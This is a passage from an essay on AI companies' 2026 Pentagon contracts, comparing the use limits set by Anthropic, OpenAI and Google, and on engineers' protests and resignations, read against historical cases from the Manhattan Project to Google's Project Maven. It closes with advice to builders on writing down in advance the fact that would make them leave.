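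In a leaked memo described in Lin's ruling, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He wrote it just after OpenAI had taken his customer and before it strengthened the deal's terms. OpenAI replied that it had better means of enforcement than Anthropic because it would run the models on its own cloud computers, keep control of its safety filters and involve security-cleared staff.

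If that is true, OpenAI can interfere with the Pentagon's use of AI more easily than Anthropic could, and OpenAI should be at least as great a supply-chain risk by the appeals court's reasoning. The Pentagon evidently worried more about whether a supplier would agree to its terms than about the supplier's power to stop a particular use.

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but dropped the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". According to the report, the contract says that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful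 government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

This is the weakest of the three sets of terms. "Should not" sounds more like advice than a prohibition. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the Pentagon could watch Americans on a mass scale as long as somebody supervised the system. Google would also struggle to enforce a limit with its filters if it has to adjust them on request.

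### Five tests for a limit

A company can announce a "red line" without preventing anything. The American researcher can use five questions to test whether a red line would prevent anything, and they are applied here to each company's terms for the Pentagon.

| | Anthropic, until 2026 | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the limit written down? | yes, as two bans | yes, but tied to law and Pentagon policy | yes, as something the Pentagon "should not" do |
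| Can the supplier see violations? | no | partly, by its own account | not publicly known |
| Who interprets it? | in dispute | the Pentagon at first, but OpenAI says it can end the contract after a breach | the government |
| Will a competitor drop it? | OpenAI accepted looser terms within hours | Google accepted looser terms within two months | there is little left to drop |
| What has refusing cost? | its Pentagon business and a blacklisting | nothing, since it accepted | nothing, since it accepted |

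A limit's written wording matters more than its announcement. All three companies can say they oppose mass domestic surveillance, but only Anthropic insisted on a ban that didn't depend on existing law or human oversight. However, Anthropic's ban left "mass" undefined, as did Amodei's rule for democracies. The researcher should also check whom a limit protects. Anthropic's ban covers the surveillance of Americans, and many of the immigrants whose treatment made her object are not American citizens.

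Anthropic could not see whether its national security customers violated its limits. The limits were only contractual, and although the version of Claude built for those customers recorded risk scores for users' requests, Anthropic had no access to the scores. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International calls an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. A researcher at Anthropic therefore could not rely on those limits to keep her work from contributing to civilian deaths.

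Anthropic's best defence in Lin's court was that it could not reach its models once they were installed, but this also meant that the Pentagon could have broken the limits without the company finding out. If a supplier gives itself the means to detect and stop abuses, Michael's fear that it might switch off its model becomes more reasonable.

Neither the Pentagon nor its supplier is a good judge of what their contract's limits mean. The Pentagon has an interest in reading a limit narrowly, and the company can stretch one to cover whatever embarrasses it. An independent inspector with a security clearance could examine the records afterwards and report violations to Congress. Commanders would not have to consult anyone first, and the supplier would not see military secrets. But the inspector would have to be hard to dismiss, because in January 2025 Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general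 along with more than a dozen others.

**Will a competitor drop the limit?** The government needs only one willing supplier. If three companies each independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing a use, the chance of all three refusing would be one in eight. Joint refusal can obstruct a government, but the government may find other suppliers or methods. By 2016, every approved American manufacturer of the drugs used in lethal injections had blocked their sale for executions, although the death penalty was lawful. Some states had to delay executions, but others bought from small pharmacies under secrecy laws, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas instead.

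Anthropic's refusal still had an effect, since OpenAI would probably not have published its terms or strengthened them if Anthropic had signed quietly. Staff at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. But a legal limit on use would bind every supplier, so no company would lose a contract by respecting it. It would also address the complaint that unelected executives were making policy.

Anthropic's refusal put its revenue at risk, but the company could afford it. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another company's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. In April the D.C. Circuit called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"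 (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). By then, agencies that had cut Anthropic off in February wanted Mythos, and by autumn the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

A smaller supplier would find it much harder to refuse. If the European founder's company got most of its revenue from one ministry, a similar blacklisting could close it within months. She should negotiate limits before her company and the ministry depend on each other, and keep enough other customers to survive losing the contract.

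The Chinese engineer's employer could write limits into the licence of an open-weight model, but it could not enforce them against the state. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, yet Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on one of them. Meta could at least protest in public, but a Beijing company that accused its own army of breaking a licence would risk far more than losing a contract. The engineer's best chance to limit what the state does with a model is therefore to decline to train it for a particular task.

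## Protesting and leaving from inside

Declining a single task is one of the quieter things a builder can do after taking the job. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Voice can take the form of a petition, a lawsuit, a strike or a talk with the boss.

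Protest is more effective when the protester might leave, because managers listen more carefully. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses the critics who might have improved it. Hirschman also noticed that people can leave an organisation and still be affected by what it does. An American researcher who quits an AI company still lives under a government that uses the company's models.

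### The atomic scientists

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one. He convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using its bomb, and he never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even on Germany. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes this reasoning from an article Rotblat wrote forty years later.

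Two discoveries undermined it, as Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat was shocked but stayed because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

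Security officers responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, and the head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless, but still let him leave only on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The work carried on without him, and according to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, no other scientist left the project on moral grounds.

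Rotblat gives several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists wanted to see the test before debating its use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide.

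Some of those who stayed did protest. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, joined the project's Chicago laboratory on the condition that he could give his views on the bomb to someone at the top of the government if America built it first. In June 1945 he chaired a committee that opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. The Franck Report, as it became known, warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control much harder. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the Secretary of War. Days later, four leading physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

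Leo Szilard, whose warnings about a German bomb had helped to start the American project, then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public terms of surrender, and even then to consider the moral responsibility. About seventy scientists in Chicago signed the petition. Oppenheimer did not let it circulate at Los Alamos, Groves kept it until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

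Szilard dated the final version of his petition 17 July, the day after the first successful test. By then the Chicago laboratory had done most of what the army needed from it, so a threat to stop work would have had little effect. Scientists who put off joining the debate until after the test would have had almost no leverage left.

The atomic scientists did better after the war, when they could speak in public. In 1945 many of them lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. In 1946 Congress put it under a civilian commission instead, though the commission went on building bombs.

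### Wiener and Sakharov

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that gunners could hit them. When an engineer at an aircraft company later asked for a copy of that work to use on guided missiles, Wiener refused, and he published his reply in *The Atlantic* in January 1947. In it, he promised not to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

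Wiener admitted that the engineer could get the old paper elsewhere, so he was withholding only his future ideas. His refusal did not stop the missiles. A researcher who leaves an AI company likewise withholds only her future improvements, because the company keeps the models she has already trained.

Andrei Sakharov began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948. He later wrote that he had believed in the work because he thought a balance with the United States would prevent a war. The Chinese engineer can make the same argument, and Sakharov accepted it under Stalin, whose government killed far more of its own people than today's Chinese government does.

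Sakharov first protested from inside. In 1961 he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume nuclear tests, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then helped build the largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded that October. He had more success the next year, when he suggested to the minister in charge of nuclear weapons that the government propose a ban on all tests except those underground. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963. Sakharov thought he had helped, though the Americans had proposed something similar in 1959.

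In 1968 Andrei Sakharov wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. When it appeared abroad, the authorities removed him from secret work. In 1980 they exiled him to the closed city of Gorky for condemning the invasion of Afghanistan and kept him there for almost seven years.

The fame Sakharov gained from the bomb probably kept him out of the labour camps that held less famous dissidents. His case is weak evidence that it is best to build first and object later. That approach worked for one exceptional physicist, after twenty years in which most of his objections changed nothing, and the government kept the weapons.

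### Google's employees in 2018

In 2018 Google was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted, then decided not to renew the contract. They also published the promise about weapons and surveillance that the company dropped in 2025.

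The employees had leverage because Google was competing hard for AI specialists and the contract was small, reportedly worth about $9 million. Google did what they asked, but work on the software continued. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that Amazon and Microsoft took it over.

### The letters and resignations of 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their companies to insist on the same two limits as Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this tactic could work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

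The number of signatures rose quickly. The counts below come from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) and Nolan.

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | more than 160 | more than 40 | more than 200 | Axios |
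| 27 February | almost 400 | more than 50 | more than 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| 10 March | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Nolan |

The total later came close to a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

On 27 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would set the same limits as Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The signatories now knew where their colleagues stood, but those colleagues didn't sign the companies' contracts. Elon Musk's xAI had also reached an agreement with the Pentagon earlier that week, so the Pentagon would have had a supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

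Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI strengthened its contract, but staff, customers and outside critics were all complaining at the same time, so nobody can say how much each group influenced the change.

On 9 March more than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They used the government's own competition argument against it, warning that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness. In a passage that Turner quotes, *The New York Times* reported that the signatures reminded some Pentagon officials of 2018 and that some feared Google might back out again.

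Turner had been trying to stop Google from signing since February. He thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, because the work depends on a few people who are very hard to replace. So he concentrated on one of them, the chief scientist Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wanted Dean to tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would leave if the company signed. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and Turner spent his holidays drafting 25 pages of contract terms for Dean to propose.

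Dean signed the court brief, but Turner found no sign that he had threatened to resign. Turner guesses that Dean didn't, because the final contract contained no binding limits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, passed the 25 pages to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner also regrets asking in the petition for protection from surveillance only for Americans, which he came to think was too little.

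On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including over twenty directors and vice presidents, asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) describes a company memo telling staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

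Google had left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review. But Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) dates that decision to 11 February, before any of the letters, so the letters can't have caused it. An ethics review can stop a project whose purpose is obvious, but it is much less useful when a contract lets the customer choose the purpose later.

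Several people then left. Turner left on 9 June, and René Mayrhofer, a director in Google's Android division, resigned the same month, saying management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports it alongside the departures of several other prominent researchers. In October Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that he had quit DeepMind partly because Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. Google responded that it reviews government contracts consistently and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns.

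Sofia Liguori, who also left DeepMind in October, had been using AI to make power grids more efficient. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she came to see this work as "building the nice face of the devil". She objected to both the Pentagon deal and Google's cloud contract with Israel. A manager refused to let her discuss the Israeli contract in a team meeting, and someone deleted articles she had posted if they contained the word "genocide".

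Liguori's employment contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and she did so anyway. In November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against former employees. Google kept both military contracts, so Liguori did not get what she had asked for. But her exit made it possible for the next person who leaves to explain why, which Rotblat could not do.

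### Why the employees had less influence

The 2026 protest drew a much smaller share of employees than the 2018 protest. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and nearly 5 percent of them signed the Maven petition. By May 2026, about 1,000 of its nearly 200,000 employees, or half of one percent, had signed the letter to Pichai.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that companies hope AI will replace some of them. She said Google shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after Maven, which has made it harder for employees to organise. A DeepMind researcher told the magazine that many staff had never heard of the deal or the letter because Google had not announced the negotiations.

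Turner explains why a group's threat to resign can fail even if its members are valuable. The company can offer the most senior members a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. If a few accept, the rest doubt that leaving will achieve anything, so they stay too.

Google also had more to fear from refusing. In 2018 it risked losing one contract, but in 2026 the government had just blacklisted Anthropic. And it could argue that the Pentagon would get AI anyway, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. These pressures probably explain more than layoffs do, at least at DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the lab has not laid anyone off in years and worries about losing people it can't easily replace.

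DeepMind's British staff are trying to use that scarcity to gain lasting bargaining power through a union. They want an end to military uses of their work, an independent ethics body, and the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. They voted 98 percent in favour of unionising, but in May the company declined to recognise their unions, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that the unions asked a government committee on 12 November to order a formal ballot.

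Even a victory might not affect the Pentagon contract, because management maintains that a union may bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays. A right to refuse projects would protect the objector more than the people a project might harm, since Google could give the work to someone else. A strike could do more, because engineers have to maintain and improve the models constantly, but Liguori herself says the workers are not close to striking. She helped with the union drive but can't vote in the ballot because she resigned, which is the loss Hirschman warned about.

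### Where exit and voice cost more

Nobody knows of a similar letter from the staff of a Chinese AI company, but that is little evidence of what they think. Chinese programmers have protested about their own working conditions. In 2019 many of them used GitHub, an American site for sharing code, to campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Several Chinese browsers blocked the page, but in 2021 China's Supreme People's Court declared such hours illegal.

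The state is far harsher when the subject is its own conduct. Chen Mei and Cai Wei also used GitHub, to preserve coronavirus articles that censors had deleted, and in 2021 a Beijing court sentenced each to 15 months in prison.

Engineers may more often refuse quietly, by giving a technical excuse. In 2021 a former employee of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, told the news site Protocol that moderators had repeatedly asked for software to detect people speaking Uyghur in live videos and cut them off. The technical team decided not to build it, partly because it had too little data in the language. That may have been the real reason, but a technical excuse is one of the few that a Chinese engineer can safely give, and outsiders can't tell how often engineers give one in protest.

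Thousands of Russian scientists and science journalists signed an open letter against the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In early March parliament introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army. For many programmers, leaving was then safer than speaking out. That December the digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left and not come back. The government had tried to keep them with cheap mortgages and exemptions from conscription. Their departure gave the programmers who stayed some leverage over their living conditions but none over the war. It also meant that many of the people most likely to oppose the war were no longer in the country.

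Arkady Volozh, a founder of the Russian technology company Yandex, was living in Israel when he called Russia's invasion of Ukraine "barbaric" in August 2023. He was also trying to get off the European Union's sanctions list, so his motives may have been mixed. The next year, Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors. The search engine and its AI stayed in Russia, under owners with more reason to please the government.

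### Staying to keep out someone worse

People who say that leaving hands the work to the less scrupulous cite cases like Maven, which went to Amazon and Microsoft, and Yandex. George's friend left him to work out whether a particular replacement would do more harm, but these cases add something to that calculation.

Hirschman thought this reason for staying could become a trap. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. As an organisation's conduct worsens, even a little influence over it seems more valuable, so people can find more reason to stay just as the case for leaving grows. Colleagues also come to expect a dissenter's objections, and find them easy to ignore if the dissenter never leaves.

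Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* applies a similar test to Hassabis, who has said he wants a seat at the table when a safety issue comes up. Turner asks what Hassabis achieved with that seat, since the Pentagon contract contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. He admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The drone contest also suggests that insiders sometimes stop a project, and outsiders learned of that case only because Bloomberg saw the records.

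So the failure of the letters doesn't mean that staying is useless for the American researcher. But Arendt's warning applies to her if she can't name a decision she has changed in the past year.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Rotblat joined to deter a German bomb, and he could tell when to leave because that reason depended on a fact. By the end of 1944 there was no German bomb to deter. Dean's pledge not to "support" autonomous weapons was much harder to apply, because people can disagree about whether improving a general-purpose model counts as support.

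Along with the tasks they would refuse, builders should therefore write down which fact would remove their reason for doing the work. The fact should be one that a friend could check. For the three people in this decision, it might be one of these:

| Reason for building | Fact that would end it |
|---|---|
| The researcher wants to keep China from overtaking the United States | China falls more than two years behind, or both countries accept limits that inspectors can check |
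| She believes that Americans can still correct their government | The president defies a final Supreme Court ruling, or stops an election |
| She relies on her employer's use limits | The company signs a contract without them |
| The founder wants European hospitals to be independent of American suppliers | After two years, the product still stops working when an American supplier is cut off |
| The engineer wants China to have better medicine and industry | His manager assigns him to a tool for finding dissidents |

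The first row is closest to Rotblat's case and probably the easiest to overlook. People prepare for their government to do something terrible, but they seldom consider that the rival might stop being a threat.

People adjust to gradual change, so writing the fact down isn't enough. Rotblat stayed for months after Groves's remark. The researcher could check her list every six months and ask someone outside the company to go through it with her. She should also check it before any decision she might influence, because an objection made after the contract is signed, like a petition written after the test, is much less likely to succeed. Turner knew roughly how long he had, because the Pentagon had given AI contractors until July 2026 to accept its terms.

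The researcher should have enough savings to act if the fact comes true, without counting on shares that she would lose by leaving. Turner was unemployed after he quit, and Liguori used up sick leave and holidays before she resigned. The researcher should also have a lawyer read any promise not to criticise the company before she signs it. A foreign colleague on an H-1B work visa usually has only 60 days after a job ends to find another employer, change status or leave the country, so he needs to start looking before he resigns.

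The Chinese engineer may have to prepare earliest, because his employer becomes more likely to ask for his passport as he gets better at his work. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.
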